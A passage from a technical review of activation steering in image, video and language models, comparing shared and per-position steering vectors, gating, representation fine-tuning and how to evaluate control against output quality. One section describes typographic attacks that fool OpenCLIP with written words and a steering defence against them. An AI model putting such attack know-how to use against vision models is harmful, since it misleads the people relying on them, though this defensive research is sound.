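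The researchers took public models that others had already trained in this way. They froze the original model and added vectors to the output of every block. At each step, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference between them. Each prediction has its own vectors, and so does each half of the denoising process. Text tokens and image patches also have separate vectors, because the model processes them in separate streams. This makes 188 vectors of 1,536 numbers each. Their values don't depend on the prompt, the seed or the position within a stream.

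The vectors come from training, but not from training on the score. At every step, the model predicts a velocity, which is the direction in which to change the noisy image. The researchers added noise to images from the reinforcement-trained model, ran both models on them, and adjusted the vectors to minimise the average of

‖velocity of the steered original model − velocity of the reinforcement-trained model‖²

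For comparison, they built vectors by subtracting the original model's activations from the reinforcement-trained model's and averaging the differences over positions, prompts and denoising steps, keeping the same 188 slots. The table shows how much of the reinforcement-learning gain each kind of vector recovered.

| Model | What the score measures | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
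| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| The same, trained with fewer constraints | Human preference (PickScore) | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Rendering requested text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Drawing the requested combination of objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
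| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters (video) | Human preference (HPSv3) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion parameters (video) | Solving visual puzzles | 60.8% | 89.8% |

For one video model, the fitted vectors exceeded 100%, which is possible because the fit matches velocities and does not use the score. On Stable Diffusion, the fitted vectors raised PickScore by 1.4 points, while random vectors of the same lengths lowered it by 4.7, so the direction of the vectors matters.

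The researchers also trained only the vectors with reinforcement learning, starting from zero. These vectors achieved 104.6% of the fully trained models' gains on text and 103.6% on PickScore. In a small user study, 25 people liked the resulting images about as much as those from the fully trained models.

These results show that constant vectors are enough to produce most of the gain. The vectors also reproduce unwanted effects of reinforcement learning, including a loss of colour and diversity. The researchers don't claim that reinforcement learning itself works by adding constants, and the results don't show this.

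### Why plain averages recovered less

A single vector for all positions can be the average change in activations, or it can be fitted to best reproduce the change in output. The two vectors differ whenever the output is more sensitive to some positions than to others.

Take an invented case with ten positions and one number at each. Training lowers the number by 1 at nine background positions and raises it by 2 at the tenth. The output responds at full strength to the tenth position and at a tenth of that strength to the others. The plain average change is (−9 + 2)/10 = −0.7, which pushes the important position the wrong way. The constant with the smallest squared error in the output weights each change by the square of the response:

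(9 × 0.01 × (−1) + 1 × 2) / (9 × 0.01 + 1) = 1.91/1.09 ≈ 1.75

Both vectors are shared, have the same size, and are added at the same positions. Fitting gives little weight to positions that hardly affect the result.

For PickScore, the averaged vectors were mainly too short. Stretching them to the fitted vectors' lengths raised their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. Stretching also improved text rendering, from 0.07 to 0.20, but this was still well below the fitted vectors' 0.33. The researchers split each fitted vector into a part along the averaged vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part alone kept 96% of the gain on text.

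One reason may be that learning to write requested text changes activations in ways that vary more between inputs. To test how much of the change was constant, the researchers added only the average effect of the trained weight update at each block. This removed 62.5% of the squared difference in velocity for PickScore and 30.8% for text, while fitted vectors removed 88.4% and 68.9%, respectively.

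More than one steering direction worked. Two fits for text, one starting from the averaged vectors and the other from zero, reached almost the same gain, although the cosine similarity between their vectors was only 0.33. Comparing a steering vector's direction with that of a successful one is therefore a poor way to judge it.

The plain averages combined prompts and denoising steps as well as positions, and averaging over any of these could have cancelled part of the change. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much averaging over positions alone reduced the gain. Isolating that effect would require keeping a separate average at each position and measuring how much of the lost gain this recovers.

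### How the effect reaches the picture

The vectors contain no information about the specific words requested in a prompt, so those must come from the frozen model. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, image patches get information from text tokens through attention, where one shared shift can affect each patch differently. To test whether the improvement depends on this attention, the researchers blocked it.

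They ran the steered model but had image patches attend to the text keys and values from the unsteered model. This left only 20.5% of the gain on text and 10.5% of the gain on PickScore. The reinforcement-trained models kept 26.4% and 24.5% of their gains. Cutting the opposite route, from image patches to text tokens, left at least 84.4% of the gain in every case.

In another test, the researchers restored the route in the model trained to render text. They let its image patches read keys and values from the original model with the text-rendering vectors added, and the trained model kept 95.2% of its gain. With the PickScore vectors instead, it kept 44.0%, so the information passing through the text tokens is largely specific to the skill.

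Because so much depends on the text tokens, far fewer vectors might be enough. The researchers fitted a set for the text tokens alone, using only the prediction made with the prompt and only the first half of the denoising process. This set of 23 vectors recovered 89.5% of the gain on text and 73.7% of the gain on PickScore.

However, vectors fitted only for the image patches recovered 91.4% of the gain on text and 84.9% on PickScore. These vectors can still change how much each patch takes from the text, because they alter the patch's query. The test that cut the route used the full set of vectors, so it doesn't show how the patch-only set works.

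FLUX.1-dev relies less clearly on the text. In its later blocks, text tokens and image patches pass through the same weights, and each block adds the same vector to both. The table shows the PickScore gain when the researchers kept the vectors in the earlier blocks and varied which tokens received the vectors in the later blocks.

| Tokens that receive the later vectors | Gain in PickScore |
|---|---|
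| Text and image | 1.24 |
| Image only | 1.05 |
| Text only | 0.62 |
| None | 0.92 |

Adding the later vectors to the text tokens alone was worse than leaving them out. Fitting one vector for text tokens and another for patches gained 1.22, no better than fitting one vector for both. The text route is therefore well established for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but it isn't a general rule for image models.

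### New faces need more than a constant

Shared vectors did less well when the original model had to learn something it couldn't draw. The researchers invented six people and taught each one to FLUX.1-dev using DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures. They then fitted shared vectors to the results and used face-recognition software to measure how closely the generated faces matched the intended person. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of DreamBooth's gain.

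For comparison, a LoRA (a small update to the weights) with as many parameters as the vectors recovered 81% to 91% of the gain. Like the vectors, a LoRA of this kind pushes activations along a few fixed directions, but the strength of each push depends on the activation at that position. On four existing characters and objects, the vectors recovered 73% to 95% and the LoRA 94% to 100%. The vectors reproduced the general appearance of a cat toy but lost its painted face.

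The same kind of LoRA had no detectable advantage over the vectors on the reinforcement-trained image models, and it did worse on the Wan 2.1 video model, at 69.7% against the vectors' 111.9%. So adjusting the strength to each position and input helped with new subjects but not with skills improved by reinforcement learning. The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning steers a model towards what it can already compute. A new face has details the model lacks, and a constant vector can't easily supply them.

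That reading is plausible, but a face also differs from a preference score in that its details have to appear at particular places. A steering vector that varies by position may be better at putting them there. Teaching a model something new that covers the whole picture, such as an unfamiliar texture, would help to separate the effect of novelty from the effect of location.

### One vector for each text token

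*SHIFT* uses a separate vector for each text position and adds none directly to the image patches. It is mainly meant to stop FLUX.1 from drawing a concept. To suppress the cartoon dog Snoopy, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included Snoopy. They ran the model for one denoising step, averaged the differences between the paired activations at each text position, and scaled every vector to length 1. A concept needs 9,728 vectors because FLUX.1 has 512 text positions and the method steers 19 blocks.

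During generation, the method subtracts each vector at its own text position. The strength is the same across positions but depends on the prompt. It is zero if the prompt is unrelated to the concept, and it rises if a classifier detects the concept in the activations. The classifier uses the average over all text tokens, even though the method removes the concept with a separate vector at each position. The method also steers a summary of the whole prompt that the model receives by another path.

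In tests on the fast version of FLUX.1, prompts from a safety benchmark produced 612 detections of nudity without steering and 105 with it. The best competing method in that comparison, which edits the model's weights, resulted in 342. Steering lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text, from 28.0 to 14.4 on the Snoopy prompts and by at most 1.3 points for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators.

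Separate vectors for text tokens don't produce local changes in the picture. When the researchers tried to remove hats, glasses and smiles, raising the steering strength cut the share of images with the unwanted feature from 79.5% to 49.1%, but it also increasingly changed the area outside the feature. They call precise local editing an unsolved problem for the method.

The paper's appendix compares separate vectors for each text position with their average, using an earlier variant that steers the attention output instead of the block output. Both versions used the same nominal strength. The table gives the CLIP score for Snoopy and the average FID for the five subjects that should not change. A higher FID means the images differ more from the unsteered ones.

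| Vectors | Snoopy's CLIP score | Change in the other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | – |
| One per text token | 15.9 | 98.9 |
| One average for all text tokens | 22.8 | 89.6 |

The separate vectors lowered Snoopy's score by 12.4 points, and the average lowered it by 5.5. The average also disturbed the other subjects a little less. A lower strength would have both effects too, so the averaged vector might match the separate ones if it were stronger. Results from the main method give a rough idea of how much more that would disturb the other subjects. Increasing the strength there lowered Snoopy's score from 21.5 to 16.7 and raised the change in the other subjects by 30%. Switching from averaged to separate vectors lowered the score by more than that and raised the change by only 10%. This favours separate vectors, but the evidence comes from one character at one strength, in a variant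 that the researchers don't otherwise recommend.

It's a little surprising that using a separate vector for each position works at all on new prompts, where the important word may be in a different position. These vectors even suppressed Snoopy when the prompt said "Charlie Brown's dog". Padding may explain this. A short prompt fills only a few of the 512 positions, and the padding tokens in the rest play much the same role in every prompt. If those tokens absorb the concept through attention, most of the vectors will still match their positions in any short prompt. Steering only the padding, or only the words, would test this.

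### Directions in older image models

Researchers had used a separate vector for each position in an image well before this. Many earlier diffusion models were U-Nets, which shrink the picture to a coarse grid and then enlarge it. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) steered the coarsest grid, which had 8 × 8 positions with 512 numbers each. They subtracted the activations of faces without a feature from those of faces with it, and kept all 64 positions separate. The resulting vectors controlled smiles, glasses, age and the angle of the head.

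This was easier than steering a video for two reasons. The whole field had 32,768 numbers at each denoising step, about as many as Wan 2.1 has positions, so a few dozen labelled faces were enough to find the field for a smile. The faces were also aligned, so a given place on the grid nearly always showed the same feature. Haas and colleagues found that directions were less interpretable in models of churches and bedrooms, whose layouts vary. They searched without labels, so their result only suggests that labelled fields would have the same problem.

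### What could explain the different results

The rolling ball and the reinforcement-learning gains are the clearest cases for separate and shared vectors respectively. The two experiments differ in at least five ways:

| | Rolling ball | Reinforcement-learning gains |
|---|---|---|
| What the vectors change | The path of one object | Scores for preference, text, composition or puzzles |
| Where the vectors come from | Probes that read activations | A fit to the model's output |
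| Where they go | Video patches | Image patches and text tokens, or video patches |
| Layers steered | One | Every block |
| Denoising steps steered | The first quarter | All |

The distinction between local and global changes can explain at most part of these results. The ball's motion is local and image quality is global, which fits the 3% figure and the poor results for painted faces. But rendering the words on a sign is also a local change, and fitted shared vectors recovered 94.4% of that gain. One of the Wan 2.2 puzzles, in which the model has to draw a red circle around the right option, is local too.

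A better distinction may be whether the vector has to supply the specific content. The prompt already specifies the sign's text, and the first frame of the puzzle shows the options, so the vector only has to make the model use this information better. For the rolling ball, the vector had to supply "right" because the prompt allowed both directions. It also has to supply a new person's face, which is in neither the prompt nor the original model. This account fits all the results, but nobody has tested it. One test would be to give a video model a prompt that includes "right" and check whether a shared vector makes it follow the instruction more often.

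How a vector is obtained may matter as much as whether each patch gets its own. Kneifl and colleagues tried shared vectors taken from probes, but not ones fitted to the output. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, plain averages recovered as little as 12.2% of the gain in a case where fitted vectors recovered 95.9%. Had the researchers tried only averages, they might have concluded that one constant can't improve composition. Similarly, a shared vector fitted to make the ball roll right could work even though the probe's vector didn't.

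Video itself is less likely to be the problem, because fitted shared vectors worked on two video models, one of them a smaller version of Wan 2.1. But those vectors were applied in every block, while Kneifl and colleagues steered only one block. Small changes in 30 blocks can add up to a large effect without any one of them moving an activation far from its normal range.

Text tokens may offer another way to steer motion. In the smaller Wan 2.1, adding a constant to each block's text input recovered 95% of the preference gain, with nothing added to the video patches. But in the rolling-ball test on CogVideoX-1.5, writing "right" in the prompt turned only 1.7% of the balls, so the text has little influence over direction there. A vector can still shift the text tokens further than any wording does, but no experiment has tested this for motion.

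Some methods also fall between using one vector for everything and one for each patch. *D-Scope* (2026), for instance, adds a shared direction only to the image patches inside a mask. The ball's path doesn't exist yet, but a researcher could choose one first and place a mask along it.

The most useful missing experiment would compare shared and separate vectors on the rolling ball, with each kind either averaged or fitted. All four versions would need to act in the same layers and steps of one model, over a range of strengths. If the fitted shared vector turned the ball, the earlier failure would have come from how the vector was computed. If only the separate vectors turned it, controlling the ball's motion would require a different vector at each patch.

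## Shared directions whose strength varies by position

The vectors in a per-position field can differ in direction and in length. Several methods keep one direction for all positions and vary only how far to push along it. They replace the activation at position s with

h_s + α g_s v

where v is the shared direction, α is the overall strength and g_s is a weight for position s, usually between 0 and 1. If every g_s is 1, this is ordinary steering with a shared vector. For 1,000 positions, this form needs one direction and 1,000 weights, while a full field needs 1,000 separate vectors.

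The table compares the main ways to set the weights while the model runs, including three that use more than one direction.

| Method | What positions share | What varies | What the method needs while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector everywhere | Direction and strength | Nothing | Nothing about the positions |
| Activation-dependent strength | Direction, and the rule for the strength | Strength | The activation at each position |
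| Mask | Direction | Strength | The positions that the object or region covers |
| One vector per token type | The vector, within a type | The vector, between types | The type of each token |
| One direction per patch, removed where present | The removal rule | Direction and strength | The activation, and its place in the grid |
| Per-position field | Nothing | Direction and length | A match between the new positions and the original ones |

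### Ten patches, two of them with the object

In a hypothetical picture of ten patches, a banana appears in patches 4 and 5. The aim is to add a vector of length 1 to those two patches and nothing to the rest.

An activation-dependent method computes a score from each activation and converts it to a weight with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose patch 4 scores 3, patch 5 scores 1 because the banana covers only part of it, patch 8 scores 1 because it shows a lemon, and the other seven patches score −3.

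| What the researcher adds | Patch 4 | Patch 5 | Patch 8 (lemon) | Each of the other seven | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A uniform push | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| A push through an exact mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A push with activation-dependent strength | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The exact mask has no error, but it requires knowing where the banana is. A mask that is one patch out of place has an error of 2, the same as without steering, and one that misses the banana altogether has an error of 4. The activation-dependent push doesn't require the banana's location, and most of its error comes from the lemon.

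### A strength computed from each activation

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a weight of this kind, which they call a gate. It works with any steering method T:

(1 − g_s) h_s + g_s T(h_s), with g_s = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ·h_s + b)))

If T adds αv, this simplifies to h_s + α g_s v.

The researchers fitted the gate's parameters, θ and b, in each layer by logistic regression, using 32 examples of the behaviour they wanted to change and 32 neutral ones. The individual tokens weren't labelled for toxicity, so the researchers trained the gate on activations averaged over each example. When the model runs, the gate acts on each position separately.

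They tested the gate on toxic text, adding it to Contrastive Activation Addition among other methods. The table gives the toxicity of the output at the best strength that kept the model's other abilities close to normal. (Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and accuracy on a multiple-choice exam could fall by at most 3%.)

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
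|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| The same with the gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

The gate could help by leaving harmless texts alone or by picking out the right tokens within a toxic one, and this comparison doesn't separate the two. CAST, which makes one yes-or-no decision per input, reached 11.5%, 14.1% and 11.1%, but it differs from the gated method in other ways. A cleaner test would give every token in a text the average of that text's gate values.

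Leaving harmless texts alone matters. In one example, a model steered away from bananas was given the opening of a fairy tale. With plain steering, it wrote about programming. With the gate and twice the steering strength, it wrote about an old man with many children.

They then steered an image model to blur pictures of bananas and five other subjects. Without the gate, every picture became blurred. With it, pictures of the chosen subject changed much more than the others. But within a picture of a banana, the gate's values were highest over the banana and still well above zero elsewhere, and the blur spread beyond the fruit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't locate bananas precisely, even though it sets a separate strength for each position.

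Training on averages may partly explain the spread. A signal of 1 on two patches out of ten has the same average as a signal of 0.2 on all ten, so the gate can learn from either. Attention can spread the information that a picture contains a banana to every patch, and a gate that relies on this information will open everywhere. Training on individually labelled patches would test this explanation. The map of gate values may also exaggerate the spread, because the researchers enlarged the maps from all layers to the size of the picture and averaged them.

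A gate that can't detect the behaviour gives values near 0.5 at every position, which is equivalent to ordinary steering at about half strength. The researchers also trained the gate and the steering method together. This version needs a penalty for changing neutral examples, because otherwise training leaves the gate open for every input.

### Why a rank-one weight update is a fixed direction

Changing a model's weights can have a very similar effect. A weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx. A rank-one update adds the matrix vwᵀ, in which every column is a multiple of v. The output becomes

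(W + vwᵀ)x = Wx + (w·x)v

The output therefore always moves along v, and the input sets only the distance and sign. With w = (1, 0), an input of (3, 2) moves the output by 3v, (0, 2) leaves it unchanged, and (−3, 2) moves it by −3v. Unlike a logistic gate, the weight on v can be negative and has no upper limit.

A rank-r update has r such directions, each with its own weight. A LoRA of this kind reproduced new faces better than constant vectors did.

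The same operation can act directly on an activation. Bao and colleagues give the formula for one such method, DiReFT, which at rank one is

h + v(w·h + b)

If w is zero, the method adds the constant vector bv, so ordinary steering is the special case in which the strength does not depend on the activation.

### Tied and untied positions in representation fine-tuning

DiReFT comes from *ReFT* (2024), which introduced representation fine-tuning. This approach freezes the model's weights and trains small changes to its activations instead. The main method in the paper, LoReFT, first removes whatever the activation already has along a direction and then sets a new amount. At rank one, with a direction r of length 1, it is

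h + r(w·h + b − r·h)

If w is zero, every steered token ends up with the same amount, b, along r. A token that already has this amount doesn't change.

The researchers compared several versions on four arithmetic tests with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA:

| What happens at each steered token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add the same vector | 31.3% |
| Set the same amount along the chosen directions | 37.1% |
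| Set an amount computed from the activation (LoReFT) | 42.6% |

The first two versions have the same number of parameters, so the gain of almost six points comes from accounting for what the activation already contains. The further gain is harder to interpret, because LoReFT has about twice as many parameters and the researchers tuned the training settings for it.

LoReFT and DiReFT act only on the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. These tokens can all share one set of parameters (tied), or each position can have its own (untied). This is the trained counterpart of choosing between one steering vector for all positions and a separate vector for each. A search on held-out maths problems selected tied parameters for LoReFT and untied ones for DiReFT, while both methods used tied parameters for instruction following. The researchers advise tying as much as possible, because it reduces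 the parameter count and can improve performance.

The searches behind that advice also varied many other settings, which weakens it as evidence. "Untied" also seems to have meant one set of parameters for the first tokens and another for the last, rather than the separate set for each token that the definition implies. The researchers say that tying halves the number of parameters, which is consistent with two sets. The parameter counts for DiReFT support this. It acted on up to 22 tokens in each of eight layers, and its reported size, 0.031% of the model's, matches two sets per layer. Separate sets for all 22 tokens would have needed 11 times as many parameters. The searches therefore appear to have compared sharing across the whole prompt only with sharing within each end of it.

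The researchers also found that changing a single token always worked less well than changing several, although changing too many slowed training. LoReFT scored lower than a LoRA on arithmetic (42.6% against 46.9%) but higher on commonsense questions (80.2% against 74.7%). The researchers suggest that a change confined to the prompt has less effect on longer answers.

### A mask over part of a video

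Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2026), in *TokenDial*, built sliders for generated video, which can make a campfire larger or a person run faster by a chosen amount. Each slider has one vector per layer, with as many numbers as an activation. The method adds this vector to every patch i, multiplied by a mask value s_i between 0 and 1:

h_i + s_i Δ

The mask has a value for each patch in space and time, so a user can brighten an aurora only towards the end of a clip. The vector doesn't depend on the number of patches, so it can be used on a longer clip, but the mask has to fit the new clip. Liu and colleagues trained their vectors on clips of 32 frames and used them on clips of up to 64, adding the same vector to the extra patches.

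They kept the video model frozen and trained the vectors based on the vectors' effect on its output. For changes in appearance, they used a separate model that interprets video to check whether the output had changed as intended, and a penalty to discourage other changes. Different layers needed different vectors. In a test on the smaller Wan 2.1, using one vector for all 30 layers reduced a slider's range from 0.51 to 0.19 on a CLIP-based measure.

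The mask can come from the user or from the model's own attention. If it comes from attention, the first two denoising steps run without a mask. At the second step, the method measures the attention between each patch and the word for the object, such as "campfire", and uses the result as the mask for the remaining steps.

| Measure | Without a mask | With the automatic mask |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the slider (higher is stronger) | 0.499 | 0.460 |
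| Visible difference from the original (lower is better) | 0.298 | 0.249 |
| Preservation of the background, out of 5 | 4.905 | 4.959 |

The mask reduced the visible difference by about 16% and the slider's range by about 8%. Some of the reduction in visible difference may come from a weaker edit, since that difference includes the change the user wanted.

The slider worked well even without a mask, whereas a pooled vector had failed to turn the rolling ball. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues trained their vectors on the output. The task also differs, because their motion sliders change the amount of movement and don't have to supply a new direction.

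### Keeping the mask on a moving object

A mask fixed after the second denoising step works for a campfire, which stays in one place. But a moving object covers different patches at different times, and steering can change its path. If a vector makes a person run faster, the person reaches the edge of the frame sooner, but the mask may still mark the earlier path. A mask that misses the object completely is worse than no steering, as the ten-patch example shows.

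Steering a moving object therefore requires tracking it while the model is still generating the video, a problem none of these methods has solved. A method could re-estimate the location at every denoising step and move the mask accordingly, but the early steps probably influence the object's path most, and the picture is noisiest then. An activation-dependent gate updates at every step, but the gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues couldn't precisely locate a banana in a still image, so it would probably need better training before it could follow a moving ball.

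### One vector for each type of token

Locating an object is difficult, but a model's software can always distinguish text tokens from image tokens. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) used this distinction in three vision-language models, which had to answer questions such as whether one object was to the left or right of another.

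The researchers changed the outputs of between 1 and 12 attention heads, at every token. For each head, they computed one average μ and one direction v from image tokens, and another pair from text tokens. The direction is the difference in means between examples with opposite answers, such as "left" and "right", scaled to length 1. The rule is

h + α((h − μ)·v)v

This multiplies the head's deviation from its average, measured along v, by 1 + α. With the paper's α of 2.75, a small deviation towards "left" becomes 3.75 times as large.

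The rule has to use each token type's own average. Suppose image tokens average 4 along v and text tokens average 0, whatever the answer. If there are equal numbers of both, the pooled average is 2. A neutral image token then appears to deviate by 2, so the rule pushes it by 5.5, and it pushes a neutral text token by 5.5 in the opposite direction. With separate averages, the rule leaves both tokens unchanged.

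Steering raised the F1 score, a measure of how well the models answered, by an average of 7.2 points in Gemma 3, 2.0 in InternVL3.5 and 6.3 in Ministral 3. Adding a constant vector lowered it by 0.2 to 0.4 points. However, the constant vector came from differences between correctly and wrongly answered examples, so the two methods differed in direction as well as in the rule for the strength. The comparison also doesn't show how much the separate statistics contributed. In the later blocks of FLUX.1-dev, separate constant vectors for text and image tokens were no better than one vector for both. Separating the token types may help less with a constant vector because it doesn't compare activations with an average.

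The rule can't correct a head that leans towards the wrong answer, because it amplifies that lean too. If the head's output is close to its average, the rule barely changes it. Stöhr and colleagues suggest this is why steering didn't help Gemma on questions about front and behind, where its accuracy was no better than chance.

### One direction per patch, removed only where it is present

A method can also give every patch its own direction and make the strength depend on the activation. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) used this combination to protect OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, against typographic attacks. In these attacks, a word written on a picture makes the model name something the picture doesn't show.

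The researchers compared images with and without the added text. At each patch, they scaled the two activations to length 1, subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences over all pairs. This gives a direction v_p for each patch p. While the model runs, the method measures how much of v_p the activation contains and removes it only if the amount is positive:

c_p = (h_p·v_p)/‖v_p‖²

h_p − α max(c_p, 0) v_p

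For example, let v_p = (0, 2) and α = 1. An activation of (3, 4) has c_p = 2 and becomes (3, 0). An activation of (3, −4) has c_p = −2 and stays the same. Subtracting a fixed vector would push it further from zero. The researchers applied the rule only within a circuit, a set of connections they had found to carry the attack.

| Measure | Large text | Small text | Bezel-style text |
|---|---|---|---|
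| Attack success, before and after steering | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Steering almost eliminated the attacks and cost little accuracy on clean images, except in the bezel-style case, where accuracy fell by about seven points.

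A separate direction for each patch is easier to estimate here than in video, because this model divides an image into only 49 patches. But the defence still depends on where text appeared in the training images. If a word appears somewhere else, the direction at that patch may be mostly noise. Removing only positive components doesn't fully prevent damage, since about half of all activations have a positive component along an arbitrary direction.

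Random circuits of the same size didn't protect the model in the same way, so the choice of connections matters. Testing the same circuit with one direction averaged over all patches would show whether the separate directions matter too.

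## Measuring control strength and naturalness

Adding a vector at 200 positions causes far more change than adding it at one, so comparing two choices of positions at equal strength mostly measures how many positions each uses. A fairer comparison sets the strength separately for each choice so that both give the same amount of control, then measures how much each damages the output.

### Why equal strengths aren't comparable

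Gao and colleagues applied a difference-in-means vector at different tokens and, for each choice of tokens, looked for the lowest strength at which most outputs became corrupted or incoherent.

| Where the vector goes | Limit for Gemma 2B | Limit for Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

For Gemma, a strength of 5 is the limit when steering all prompt tokens, but only a tenth of the limit when steering the last token. Comparing the two methods at 5 would therefore compare a model that is about to break down with one that the vector has barely affected.

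The number of steered positions doesn't explain all the strength limits, so they have to be found by experiment. Replies in this experiment had up to 32 tokens, so steering all generated tokens adds the vector about 31 times, yet the limit is the same as for steering a single prompt token. This may be because the model can still use the unsteered prompt when it generates the reply.

The limits are also rough, because Gao and colleagues needed them only to decide which strengths to test. They measure how much steering a token tolerates rather than how well steering at that token controls the output. For example, a token that tolerates a strength of 50 may need a strength of 40 before the output changes at all.

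Vectors also differ in length. In the invented example about approval, the single-position vector (3, 3) has length 4.2 and the pooled vector (2, 1) has length 2.2, so the same strength pushes almost twice as far with the first. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by scaling every vector to length 1 and multiplying it by a fraction of the length of each activation they steer. This makes pushes comparable at one position, but steering at 200 positions still makes a larger total change than steering at one. Fixing the total change doesn't make the comparison neutral either, because steering at one position then applies all of it to a single token.

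### Matching control before comparing quality

A comparison between choices of positions can go as follows:

1. For each choice, raise the strength until most outputs break.
2. Test a range of strengths below that limit. Gao and colleagues used 25 evenly spaced ones.
3. At every strength, score control and quality separately, using the same prompts for every choice and, for images, the same starting noise.
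4. Plot quality against control, with one curve for each choice.
5. Compare the curves at the same level of control.
6. Check the result on prompts that played no part in choosing the strengths.

Here is an invented comparison between steering every token and steering only the last prompt token. Control is the share of replies that express the concept, and quality is accuracy on an unrelated task.

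| Tokens steered | Strength | Control | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% | 90% |
| Every token | 1 | 30% | 86% |
| Every token | 2 | 55% | 78% |
| Every token | 3 | 70% | 66% |
| Every token | 4 | 85% | 45% |
| Last prompt token | 3 | 4% | 90% |
| Last prompt token | 15 | 40% | 88% |
| Last prompt token | 30 | 70% | 81% |
| Last prompt token | 45 | 74% | 60% |

At a strength of 3, steering every token gives 70% control, while steering only the last prompt token gives 4%. Steering the last prompt token also reaches 70% control at a strength of 30, and it then keeps 81% accuracy, compared with 66% for steering every token. Zhu and Zhu similarly found that short steering often kept more accuracy at similar control. However, steering the last prompt token never reaches 85% control, while steering every token does. Plotting whole curves shows this limit, which comparing the methods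 only at 70% control would hide.

One can also fix quality and compare control. In their tests on emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues took each method's strongest effect among the strengths that kept fluency and relevance to the prompt above 85%. They repeated the comparison with other thresholds because the ranking of methods might change with the threshold. They tested every method at the same set of strengths, which is reasonable for comparing directions but would be a poor way to compare positions. In Gemma, strengths between 0 and 5 cover the whole usable range for steering all prompt tokens together, but only the bottom tenth of the usable range for steering the last prompt token alone.

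Combining control and quality into one score makes ranking easy but loses information. With the harmonic mean that Bao and colleagues used, ratings of 0.5 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency give 3/(2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 also give 1, even though the first text is fluent but barely expresses the concept, and the second expresses it strongly but is hard to read.

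### Variation across inputs

Two steering vectors can have the same average effect even though one is much less reliable. For example, one vector might raise a score by 2 points on every prompt, while another raises it by 6 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest. The share of prompts where the score moves in the wrong direction shows this difference, as does a plot of the change on each prompt.

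Gao and colleagues recorded the steering strength at which the concept first appeared for each prompt. They also compared the activations for a version of each prompt that asks for the concept with those for a version that doesn't. Prompts with similar activation differences did not tend to need similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034), so this similarity did not help predict the strength a new prompt would need. An average strength can be too weak for some prompts and strong enough to damage the output for others.

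A judge should label "no effect" and "broken output" as separate failures, because more steering strength may fix the first but will probably worsen the second. Gao and colleagues used a large Llama model as the judge to sort outputs into normal, concept-related and corrupted. Its labels matched a human's on 94% of 102 outputs.

Results can also vary with the vector itself. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* repeated the fitting for image models with three random seeds, and the gains in PickScore, about 1.4 points, differed by at most 0.006. Results may vary much more for methods based on a few dozen examples.

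### Naturalness in text

Natural text is fluent (each sentence reads well) and coherent (the sentences fit together and stay on the subject). The model should also still be able to do its task, such as solving a problem or summarising the right article.

Perplexity under an ordinary language model can reveal garbled sentences, but repetitive text may score well because a repeated word is easy to predict. Distinct-2 measures repetition by dividing the number of different pairs of neighbouring words by the total number of pairs. "Waves and waves and waves" has four pairs but only two different ones, so it scores 0.5. Neither measure shows whether a fluent solution reaches the right answer, so the comparison should also include task accuracy.

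In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested how steering affects summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered 13 models for topic, sentiment, reading difficulty and toxicity, at strengths from −5 to 5. Stronger steering gave more control over every property except toxicity, which hardly responded below a strength of 2. Quality fell substantially in all the models once the strength passed 2 in either direction. When they steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 towards toxicity, quality began to fall at a strength of 1, before toxicity had responded much.

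The decline had two stages. At first, the summaries included invented facts that suited the target sentiment, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At higher strengths, they degenerated into repeated words associated with the vector. The first stage is easier to miss because an invented sentence can be fluent and the sentiment score goes up. Comparing a summary with a human-written one helps, but the two can share most of their words and still disagree on an important fact.

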